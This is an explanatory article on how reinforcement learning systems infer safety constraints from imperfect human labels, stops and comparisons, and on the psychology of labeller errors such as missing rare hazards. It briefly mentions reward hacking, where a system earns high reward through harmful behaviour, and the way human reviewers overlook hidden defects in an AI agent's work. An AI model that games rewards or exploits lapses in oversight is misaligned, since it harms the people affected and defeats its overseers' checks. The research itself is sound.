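# Learning safety constraints from noisy human feedback

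## How does a system learn a safety limit from what people tell it?

In machine learning, a system can learn what it must not do from the judgements of people who watch it. A person might label a stretch of driving unsafe, pick the safer of two robot movements, press a stop button or push a robot arm aside, and a program turns these signals into a limit on the system's later behaviour. People make mistakes, so the limit can be too loose or too strict. Most of the research is in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward.

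Reward alone is a poor way to express a prohibition. If a delivery robot earns ten points for arriving early and loses five for brushing against a passer-by, brushing past people pays. A constraint is a condition that behaviour must satisfy whatever reward it would earn by breaking it. The usual way to write one down is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It contains the states the system can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and two separate functions. The reward function r(s, a) measures how well action a in state s serves the task. The cost function c(s, a) gives a number for how unsafe that action is, often 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write the problem of finding a policy π as

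$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The system must earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping its average total cost within the budget d. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues that keeping the sums of reward and cost separate guards against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through harmful behaviour.

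*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a budget limits the average cost, setting it at the lowest possible cost, normally zero, makes the constraint hard, meaning every run has to comply. A larger budget makes the constraint soft, so some runs may go well over the limit as long as others stay far enough under it.

### Why nobody simply writes the cost function down

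The formula takes c and d as given. For a self-driving car, the reward is easy to specify, since travel time will do, but the cost function is harder. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) points out that it would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and everything else a car can do wrong, taking into account every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a surgical robot handling soft tissue. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that experts sometimes cannot state the rule because it is part of their skill.

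Some safety limits also vary from person to person, a difficulty that better engineering would not remove. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant where some diners feel secure with a serving robot a foot or two away and others want it to keep back. The limit is whatever distance each diner would accept, which the system can learn only by asking.

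Research differs on how much the learner knows at the start. Chirra and colleagues assume a known budget and an unknown cost function. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) leaves both unknown. Adding the same amount to the budget and to the total cost of every run then leaves each run on the same side of the safety boundary, the line between what the constraint permits and what it forbids, so no number of safe/unsafe labels can distinguish the two versions. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing the threshold at zero and learning costs relative to it.

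### What people can tell the system

Explicit feedback is a signal a person deliberately gives to judge the system's behaviour. Its main forms differ a good deal in what a learner can conclude from them about the safety limit.

- A label on a single state or action. The owner of a cleaning robot, in the example of Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, marks an action in a given situation as safe or unsafe. The learner gets one point on a known side of the boundary, with no indication of how far away the boundary is.
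- A label on a segment, a stretch of consecutive steps. Chirra and colleagues ask the labeller to mark a segment unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. A "safe" verdict then clears every step, while an "unsafe" one leaves open which step was at fault. Low and Kumar use a different rule, one label for a whole run according to whether its total cost exceeded the budget, so a run can contain several costly steps and still count as safe.
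- An ordinal rating, such as bad, neutral or good. *POLAR* (2022) treats the categories as stretches of one underlying scale with thresholds between them. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) uses just two, unsafe and safe, which makes the threshold itself the boundary. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) ratings mark out a "region of avoidance", for instance among the gaits of an exoskeleton that the user has to wear while judging it.
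- A comparison. The person picks the safer of two behaviours, and the learner obtains an order without a limit: both may be safe, or neither. Li and colleagues therefore collect safe/unsafe labels as well. They treat such a label as one more comparison, between the run in question and an imaginary run whose cost exactly equals the budget.
- A stop. The danger lies where the person halted the system or somewhat further along its course. Feldman and colleagues record the last state before the stop as an unsafe one, and accept that a cautious viewer will stop early and so produce a more cautious boundary. Silence counts too. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the runs that nobody stopped as evidence of safe behaviour.
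- A directional correction. A passenger who tells a car "left", without saying how far, points towards safer behaviour. In the method of Xie and colleagues each correction cuts away part of the remaining set of possible constraints, and a few tens of corrections were enough to teach a robot.

Longer stretches of behaviour give the labeller more context, but they make it harder to find the step that led to the judgement. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that step-by-step feedback is easier to learn from but tedious to give. They also class emergency stops as implicit feedback, because a person usually stops a machine to prevent harm, not to teach it. But if a supervisor knows that the system learns from stops, the stop is a deliberate judgement like any other.

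*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave fewer candidate rewards than stops or corrections do. Comparisons can pair runs from different starting points, whereas a correction only compares runs from the same start. The proof is about rewards and assumes error-free answers, so it only suggests that the same might hold for safety limits.

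A system can instead infer safety limits from demonstrations by experts who perform the task well. If the experts avoided something that would have earned more reward, the learner concludes that it is probably forbidden. Explicit feedback doesn't require anyone who can perform the task, and it can cover unsafe behaviour that no expert would demonstrate.

### The learning loop

Learning usually goes in rounds, each with four steps.

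1. The system acts under its current policy, in simulation or in the world, and records what happened.
2. A person gives feedback on some of it. To save labour, Chirra and colleagues show the labeller only those runs that contain enough states unlike anything already labelled.
3. The program re-estimates the constraint from all the feedback so far.
4. The system changes its policy to earn as much reward as the new estimate allows, and the next round begins.

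Steps 2 and 4 depend on each other. A changed policy leads the system into states that no labeller has judged, where the estimated cost is little better than a guess. One large batch of labels at the start may therefore not be enough, which is why Chirra and colleagues look for novel states.

In many published experiments, no human takes part in step 2. Low and Kumar used a script that applied the true rule. Poletti and colleagues trained their agent with a simulated teacher, whose stops followed the same formula that the learner assumed. They separately compared the formula with the answers of 100 volunteers. Kaufmann and colleagues note that simulated feedback is common across the field. Such experiments can show that the loop works when feedback matches the designers' expectations, but they are much weaker evidence about people.

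### A robot that must keep its distance

Suppose a robot works near one person and must stay at least θ metres away, but nobody has told it θ. In the CMDP, the cost is 1 when the distance is below θ and 0 otherwise, and the budget is zero. A labeller looks at observed distances and calls each one safe or unsafe. For now, assume that the labeller never errs, that θ lies between 0 and 4 metres, and that its true value is 1.3 metres.

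If the labeller calls a distance x safe, θ is at most x; if unsafe, θ is greater than x. An efficient procedure is to ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval each time.

| Distance shown | Label | Values of θ still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | safe | 0 to 2 m |
| 1 m | unsafe | 1 to 2 m |
| 1.5 m | safe | 1 to 1.5 m |
| 1.25 m | unsafe | 1.25 to 1.5 m |
| 1.375 m | safe | 1.25 to 1.375 m |

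Every label halves the interval, so after n labels its width is 4/2ⁿ metres. Five labels bring it to 12.5 centimetres and ten to less than 4 millimetres. Asking about every distance at 12.5-centimetre steps would take 31 labels to reach the same width as five labels do here.

Bennett and colleagues study the general case. They keep all the constraints that agree with the labels so far. The situations on which those constraints differ form what they call the region of disagreement. After the fifth label, that region is the strip between 1.25 and 1.375 metres. A robot that treats the whole strip as forbidden is certainly safe, and loses at most 12.5 centimetres of room.

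A drawback of halving is that someone has to see the robot at 1 metre and 1.25 metres, which are unsafe distances. This is harmless on a recording or in simulation, but not with a real person in the room. For such cases, under Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, people are asked about actions the system has not taken, in states it has already reached safely.

Each answer also permanently rules out some values of θ. Once the labeller has called 1 metre unsafe, no later label can restore a θ of 0.8. This makes the method very fast, but it is safe only with a perfect labeller, because a single wrong label could rule out the true value.

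### From ruled out to improbable

Bayesian inference replaces the list of surviving values with a probability for each. It has three ingredients. The prior is how probable each value of θ is before any feedback. The likelihood is the probability of the feedback actually received, supposing that a particular θ were the true one. The posterior is how probable each θ is once the feedback has been taken into account. If y₁, …, yₙ are the labels given to the distances x₁, …, xₙ, and the labeller's errors are independent of one another, then

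$$p(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i,\theta).$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": multiply prior by likelihood for every θ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

With a perfect labeller, each likelihood is either 1 or 0, and a probability multiplied by 0 stays at 0. If the prior is spread evenly over the 4 metres, the posterior after the five labels is spread evenly over the last 12.5 centimetres. The prior need not be flat. Poletti and colleagues use an exponential distribution, which favours small costs until stops provide evidence against them. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, which uses demonstrations, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) point out that a learner that keeps the whole posterior, rather than a simpler single best guess, can use it to choose its next question and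 to plan behaviour that works under more than one possible constraint.

If a labeller is imperfect, the likelihood can take values between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1. The noise model is the formula for this likelihood. For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option grows with its advantage over the other. For stops, Poletti and colleagues use a model in which the chance of a stop grows with the danger ahead.

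A noise model has to describe the errors people make, which are of different kinds. Random noise consists of unrelated slips, such as mis-clicks or moments of inattention, and asking again tends to average it out. Systematic bias produces errors in the same direction. A labeller who watches through a camera that makes gaps look wider will approve distances that are too short every time, and a thousand more labels from that camera will only make the learner more confident of the wrong θ. Inconsistency means that the same behaviour gets different verdicts, from two people or from one person on two days. It need not involve any error, since the standard may have changed. Xie and colleagues allow for this by representing what a user wants as a set of acceptable constraints instead of a single one.

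Two rates describe how often a labeller wrongly marks behaviour as safe or unsafe. The miss rate m is the share of unsafe cases that the labeller marks safe, and the false alarm rate f is the share of safe cases that the labeller marks unsafe. A labeller who marks 8 out of 100 distances below θ as safe has m = 0.08, however they label distances above θ. Feldman and colleagues guarantee a "miss rate" for the warning system they train, not for the labeller. They count a miss when the system fails to flag something the human viewer would have flagged, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the viewer never notices.

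## Why do people give wrong or inconsistent safety feedback?

A labeller's miss rate m and false alarm rate f are linked. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, describes how. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the theory to people who label online posts as bullying. In this account, the labeller gathers evidence for and against a violation, then compares the result with a threshold. The same account fits someone watching a robot.

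### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a labeller watches the robot pass a person and forms an impression of how dangerous the pass was. Impressions are noisy, so the same pass can look a little better or worse depending on the camera angle or the labeller's attention. In the basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, impressions of safe passes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of unsafe passes follow an identical curve with mean d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). This number is the labeller's sensitivity, and at d′ = 0 they can't tell safe from unsafe at all. The labeller says "unsafe" whenever the impression exceeds a criterion k, which gives

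$$f = 1-\Phi(k),\qquad m=\Phi(k-d'),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z.

If a labeller has sensitivity d′ = 2 and a criterion of k = 1, the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m are both about 16%. If the labeller becomes more reluctant to complain and moves to k = 2, f falls to about 2% and m rises to 50%. The labeller sees danger as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting it. Changing the criterion therefore lowers one error rate while raising the other. Lowering both requires a larger d′, for instance from a better camera angle or slower playback.

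We can also work backwards from the two error rates to the sensitivity, d′ = Z(1 − m) − Z(f), where Z is the inverse of Φ. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses this method to estimate the sensitivity of people sorting images into hazardous and safe. The method requires already knowing which images are hazardous, and it assumes the evidence follows bell curves. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that if the evidence has three peaks, the estimated threshold will be wrong. The model may also fit robot distances poorly. If the true limit is 1.3 metres, a pass at 0.2 metres looks far worse than one at 1.25, so a single m for all unsafe passes averages over easy and hard cases.

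Where should the labeller put k? That depends on how common unsafe behaviour is and on what each error costs. Let u be the share of clips that are unsafe, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm. The criterion with the lowest average cost is

$$k^{*}=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-u)\,C_f}{u\,C_m}.$$

With d′ = 2 and equal costs, it comes out as follows.

| Share of clips that are unsafe | Best criterion k* | False alarm rate f | Miss rate m |
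|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2% | 54% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.05% | 90% |

A rational labeller who considers misses and false alarms equally bad would miss nine in ten unsafe clips when only 1% of clips are unsafe. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for marking a clip unsafe at that 1% rate goes back to 1.0. An instruction such as "mark anything unsafe" doesn't specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so labellers have to choose their own ratio.

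Even people following the same careful definitions can give inconsistent labels when those definitions specify what to look for but not how much of it is enough. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist labelled 865 answer options to 200 medical questions under the same written rules as the first. The two understood the rule for the "contradiction" label identically, but still differed because they set the threshold in different places.

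*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for studying people who supervise AI, but few studies have measured how well these people detect problems. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of largely artificial checking tasks. The best data on rare hazards come from studies of other search tasks, in which people look for tumours, weapons or letters of the alphabet.

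### Rare hazards

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among overlapping, half-transparent objects in a mock baggage check. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were negligible. Psychologists call this increase in misses for rarer targets the prevalence effect.

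People may give wrong safety feedback partly because they answer in haste. After many pictures with no target, they get used to pressing "nothing there", and in simple searches, people who are allowed to correct their last answer catch some of these mistakes. Haste is a less convincing explanation for mistakes by professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners also miss rare targets.

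The closest thing to a field test is *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

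A change of criterion alone doesn't quite explain these rates. The laboratory figures imply a d′ of about 1.8, and a reader with that sensitivity whose false alarms fell from 27% to 20% should miss about 17% of cancers, well below the observed 30%. The sample is small, so chance may account for some of the gap. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Readers who expect to find nothing may also stop looking sooner, and so never form an impression of the tumour.

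There is strong evidence for the wider pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent", with their decision criterion shifting by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change. Professionals shifted at least as reliably as novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

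Most of the pooled experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of displays, and many hazards are rarer than that. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarity of the particular item mattered even though the aim of the game was to find illegal items.

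A designer who measures a labeller's m on a test set that is half unsafe will therefore underestimate it for ordinary use, just as 12% would have been too low for the radiologists. The labeller's m may also rise during training, because a robot that learns to keep its distance makes fewer unsafe passes. A noise model with a fixed m would then become less accurate as the robot improves.

How far the effect carries over to labelling depends partly on whether labellers find out if they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every trial, probably because being told repeatedly that they were right to report no target taught them how rare targets were. They also cite an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people looked for road hazards in moving scenes, a task much closer to labelling a car's behaviour. The effect appeared in that experiment only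 with feedback. People who label robot clips usually get no feedback, which is some reason to expect a smaller effect. But radiologists seldom learn immediately whether a screening decision was right, and they still missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

### A standard that moves

When people classify things in plain view instead of searching for them, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead them to apply a category more broadly. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call some purple dots blue that they had earlier rejected. Participants whose mix of dots stayed the same did not. The effect persisted even when participants were warned that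 blue dots would become rarer, or were told to be consistent and paid for it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants counted fewer shades as blue.

The last experiment is closer to safety labelling. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The researchers tested the warnings and payments only on the dots, so we don't know whether a firm instruction would keep a moral standard from shifting.

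The two effects can occur in the same labelling job. Suppose a robot in training stops making gross errors. A labeller watching long videos for brief, hidden hazards may then miss more of them. The same labeller may also start to call a clearly visible gap of 1.4 metres too small, although the minimum is 1.3. The learned constraint would then be too loose about hidden hazards and too strict about visible borderline cases, so a designer can't correct both errors by asking for more caution.

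Work on people teaching machines had already found a moving standard. In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues reported that whether trainers gave a decision positive or negative feedback depended on the learner's current policy, as well as on the behaviour they wanted to teach. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how this changed the reading of feedback. An earlier method, TAMER, took a person's signal to measure how good an action is if the best possible behaviour follows it. COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, takes the signal to measure the action's advantage,

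$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

where Q is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on, and V is the total to expect from following π straight away. The advantage is positive if the action improves on what the system usually does.

People may judge a robot against its past behaviour rather than a fixed limit. For example, if the robot must stay at least 1.3 metres from people, a trainer might well approve of a pass at 1.1 metres when it used to pass at half a metre. A month later, when the robot normally keeps 1.5 metres away, the same 1.1 metres looks careless. Both judgments are sensible, but they contradict each other if a program treats them as labels for a fixed limit. This is a bigger problem for learning constraints than for learning rewards. "Better than before" is useful guidance for a reward, but a pass can be better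 than before and still be forbidden.

### Judging the act by how it ended

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. Those who were asked said that results should not affect their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) found the bias again when they repeated the first experiment.

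Giving participants all the information matters because a crash is legitimate evidence of risk to a labeller who doesn't know how risky the manoeuvre was. It becomes a bias when the labeller already knows the odds and still lets the result affect the label. This causes errors when the constraint concerns risk, as a minimum distance does, but not when it forbids collisions themselves, because then the label should record the result.

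Outcome bias distorts labels for near misses most. Suppose the robot passes dangerously close to a standing person, at 0.9 metres, and nothing happens. The good outcome makes the labeller more tolerant, which in signal detection terms raises the criterion for calling the pass unsafe. If the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5, with d′ = 2, the chance of labelling the pass safe rises from 16% to 31%. If the person had stepped sideways and been hit, the criterion might have dropped to 0.5 and that chance to 7%. The sizes of these shifts are invented, because Baron and Hershey's participants judged doctors and gamblers, not robots. But dangerous acts mostly end without harm, so this bias would mainly cause unsafe behaviour to be labelled safe. Accidents that were nobody's fault would add some false alarms, as when someone trips and falls against a robot that had kept well clear.

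A simple precaution is to stop the clip before the outcome and ask about the risk at that moment. The labeller then loses some context, and may not know how fast the robot was going to brake. That loss seems acceptable for a distance rule, but may not be for a complicated overtaking manoeuvre.

### Attention, effort and help from AI

Labellers can also give wrong feedback because their attention wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where either 10% or 50% of the displays held a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. This seems to conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding that rarity changes people's criterion for reporting a target.

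The two accounts may be closer than they look. Suppose a tired or bored labeller stops paying attention on a share ℓ of the clips and answers "safe" by default. Then

$$m=\ell+(1-\ell)\,\Phi(k-d'),\qquad f=(1-\ell)\,\big(1-\Phi(k)\big).$$

With d′ = 2 and k = 1, a labeller who isn't paying attention on one clip in ten has a miss rate m of 24% instead of 16%, while the false-alarm rate f drops slightly, to 14%. Anyone who fits the two bell curves to those rates will mistake some of the inattention for tolerance. The difference matters because an inattentive labeller can miss even an obvious hazard, whereas a tolerant one mainly lets borderline hazards through. Methods that treat silence as approval, like that of Poletti and colleagues, are especially vulnerable to lapses because they count a distracted supervisor's failure to intervene as approval.

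*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why paying labellers for accuracy stops working when they start from an AI system's suggested answer. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a labeller who makes effort e catches its mistake with probability q(e). The submitted label is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). A labeller who makes no effort and accepts every suggestion is right with probability 1 − p, which is 99% if the AI errs once in a hundred times.

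In the simplest case, q(e) = e, effort costs the labeller e²/2, and the employer pays R for every correct label. Extra effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp, where p is the AI's error rate, and its cost grows at the rate e, so the labeller stops at e = Rp. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the employer has to pay ten times as much per correct label for the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. Ordinary test questions with known answers don't help, since the AI gets nearly all of those right as well.

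One proposal is to plant some tasks on which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and pay labellers a bonus b for correcting it. If a share ρ of tasks is planted and the labeller values money in proportion to its amount, the labeller's effort in the simple case becomes e = ρb, however good the AI is. This result assumes a rational labeller who knows the payment rule and can't tell planted tasks from real ones.

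Planting hazards may also help with attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered extra trials with known targets and feedback through a search for rare letters, and people missed fewer targets. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind planted more often. Planted clips of a robot arm moving too fast might therefore do little to help a labeller notice a loose cable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other attempts to improve detection, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. However, rewards reduced the prevalence effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

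Reliance on AI is one of the few sources of error that researchers have measured in people judging AI systems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault, and others saw such evidence and misread it. A learner that gives more weight to confident labels would gain little from labellers like these. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of judges who could see the output of an AI system known to be right most of the time, and concludes that giving such judges useful help is difficult. Neither paper is about physical safety, but a labeller checking an automatic "safe" tag is in much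 the same position as a reviewer facing a plausible answer from a usually reliable program.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers could learn a lot about which of these errors a labeller is making by showing them the same clip again some days later without telling them. Published measurements of how often a person gives the same AI behaviour the same safety label twice are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest available measurements again come from visual search.

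*Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people looking for a letter T among Ls reliably miss 5 to 10% of targets that are in plain sight. In earlier work that it cites, missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. If the same held for safety labels, having labellers judge each case twice would catch most of the hazards they miss the first time. A labeller who misses 10% of hazards at random would miss only 1% both times.

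People can also miss a target because something about it makes it hard to find, and a second look by the same person doesn't fix that. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which observers saw each display twice, with two targets in each display. When both targets were of one kind, observers made a miss on both showings in 4.8% of displays, about what chance predicts. When the targets were of different kinds, this happened in 17.8% of displays, and the excess came from people overlooking the same target again.

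A labeller's agreement with their own earlier labels is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who always overlooks a loose cable or always approves near misses will be perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is easier to interpret if the designer records when each label was given. Verdicts that flip back and forth on the same clip suggest lapses or a borderline case, whereas a run of "safe" followed by a run of "unsafe" suggests that the labeller's standard has changed. Mixing a few old clips into every new batch would be enough to distinguish these patterns.

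## How do wrong labels move the inferred boundary?

If a labeller's miss rate m and false alarm rate f are the same in every situation, they determine where the learned boundary settles.

### From error rates to a shifted boundary

So far the robot's limit has been sharp, with every pass under 1.3 metres unsafe and every wider one safe. In practice, distance alone rarely settles the matter. A pass at 1.2 metres may be fine beside someone sitting still and dangerous beside a running child. If the learner sees only the distance x, the most it can learn is η(x), the share of passes at that distance that really are unsafe. As an invented example, let η be 82% at 1 metre, 50% at 1.3 metres and 18% at 1.6 metres, following the S-shaped curve

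$$\eta(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(x-1.3)/0.2}} .$$

A pass can get the label "unsafe" in two ways. Either it is unsafe, with probability η(x), and the labeller notices, with probability 1 − m. Or it is safe, with probability 1 − η(x), and the labeller raises a false alarm, with probability f. Adding the two gives

$$P(\text{label "unsafe"}\mid x)=(1-m)\,\eta(x)+f\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big)=f+(1-m-f)\,\eta(x).$$

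The errors squeeze the curve. It used to run from 0 to 1, and now it runs from f to 1 − m. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts cases into classes, normally forbids a distance if more than half of the passes there carry the label "unsafe". Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for η gives the true level of danger at which that happens:

$$\eta_{\text{cut}}=\frac{\tfrac12-f}{1-m-f}.$$

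Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that the best possible classifier of the noisy labels puts its boundary exactly there if m + f < 1.

If a lax labeller misses 30% of unsafe passes and raises false alarms on 2% of safe ones, the cut falls at 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71. The learner then permits any distance at which fewer than 71% of passes are unsafe. On the curve above, its limit drops from 1.3 metres to about 1.12, which is too loose. If a nervous labeller misses 5% of unsafe passes and raises false alarms on 20% of safe ones, the cut falls at 0.30/0.75, or 0.40, and the limit rises to about 1.38 metres, which is too strict. More labels from the same people won't move either boundary, because the calculation already assumes unlimited labels.

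The size of the shift also depends on how gradually safe turns into unsafe. On this curve, the limit shrinks by

$$0.2\,\ln\frac{\tfrac12-f}{\tfrac12-m}\ \text{metres},$$

where 0.2 sets the width of the zone in which distance leaves the question open. If the learner could also see who was running and who was sitting, the zone would be narrower and the same error rates would do less damage.

Once m reaches one half, the limit disappears. The labeller who weighed both errors equally and saw clips of which 10% were unsafe had m = 54% and f = 2%, which puts the cut at 1.09. No probability exceeds 1, so a learner that follows the majority of labels would forbid nothing.

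Evans and colleagues' tests of radiologists show that the direction of the error can depend on the setting. The radiologists' error rates put the cut at 0.60 in the clinic, where cancers were rare, and at 0.38 in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. People who made the same errors when labeling for safety would teach a boundary that was too loose in their ordinary work and too strict on a balanced test set. A designer who relied on the test would then try to correct for strictness when the boundary learned from ordinary work was too loose.

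### When errors leave the boundary alone

If m and f are both equal to some e below one half, the formula becomes (½ − e)/(1 − 2e), which is always ½. The labels are noisier, but with enough of them the learner still finds 1.3 metres. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that, for this result to hold for every possible η, the two error rates must be equal at each place, though they may vary from place to place.

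Unequal error rates don't move the inferred boundary if η is always 0 or 1, as in the sharp limit of the earlier sections, and both rates are below one half. The chance of an "unsafe" label is then f on the safe side and 1 − m on the unsafe side, so it crosses one half exactly at the true boundary.

Wrong labels do slow learning, though. With a miss rate of m, the share of right labels on the unsafe side exceeds the share of wrong ones by 1 − 2m, which is 0.4 for a miss rate of 30% and 1 for a perfect labeller. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues derive is inversely proportional to this margin and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the same guarantee takes about six times as many labels at a 30% miss rate as with a perfect labeller. The halving procedure for finding θ would also need more labels. A perfect labeller needs to judge each distance only once, but with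 m = 0.3, the majority of 11 labels on an unsafe distance is wrong 8% of the time, and the majority of 21 about 3% of the time, even if the labeller's errors are independent.

However, the rates have to be below one half at every distance, not just on average. A labeller who is sure that the limit is 1.1 metres will miss every unsafe pass between 1.1 and 1.3 metres. If unsafe passes are spread evenly between 0 and 1.3 metres, this labeller has an m of only 15% and an f of 0, but the learner still adopts 1.1 metres as the limit. Borderline cases are the hardest to judge, so the miss rate is most likely to exceed one half near the boundary. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives a general condition for the boundary to stay in place. The closer η(x) is to one half, the smaller the difference between the two error rates at x has to be.

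Wrong labels can harm some learning methods even when both classes are mislabelled at the same rate. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues, one class made up 10% of the cases, and 30% of all labels, chosen at random, were wrong. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours (which classifies each case by the labels of the most similar cases) and the support vector machine (which fits a boundary with a wide gap between the classes), came close to the lowest achievable error, 7%, as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, stayed worse however much data it had. It also uses the labels to estimate how common each class is, and the errors raised the share of cases labelled as the rarer class from 10% to 34%.

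Zhu and colleagues studied real human labeling mistakes using CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, in which the worst set of human labels is wrong 40% of the time. A simple classifier, trained without correcting for the errors on image features that another network had learned without labels, still got 96% of test photographs right. A large network trained from scratch did worse as errors increased, because it fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones.

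But photographs of cats and lorries are a favourable case. Few are ambiguous, and the mistakes are spread across nine wrong answers, so the right answer is usually still the most common. A safety label has only one wrong answer, and people are most likely to give it near the boundary.

### Stricter rules and false alarms

A cut at one half is an odd safety rule anyway, since it permits a distance at which 49% of passes are unsafe. A careful designer might forbid any distance at which more than a tenth of passes carry the label "unsafe". If t is the share of such labels that triggers the ban, the cut falls at

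$$\eta_{\text{cut}}=\frac{t-f}{1-m-f}.$$

On the same curve, the two rules lead to these minimum distances.

| Labeller | Ban above one half | Ban above one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.30 m | 1.74 m |
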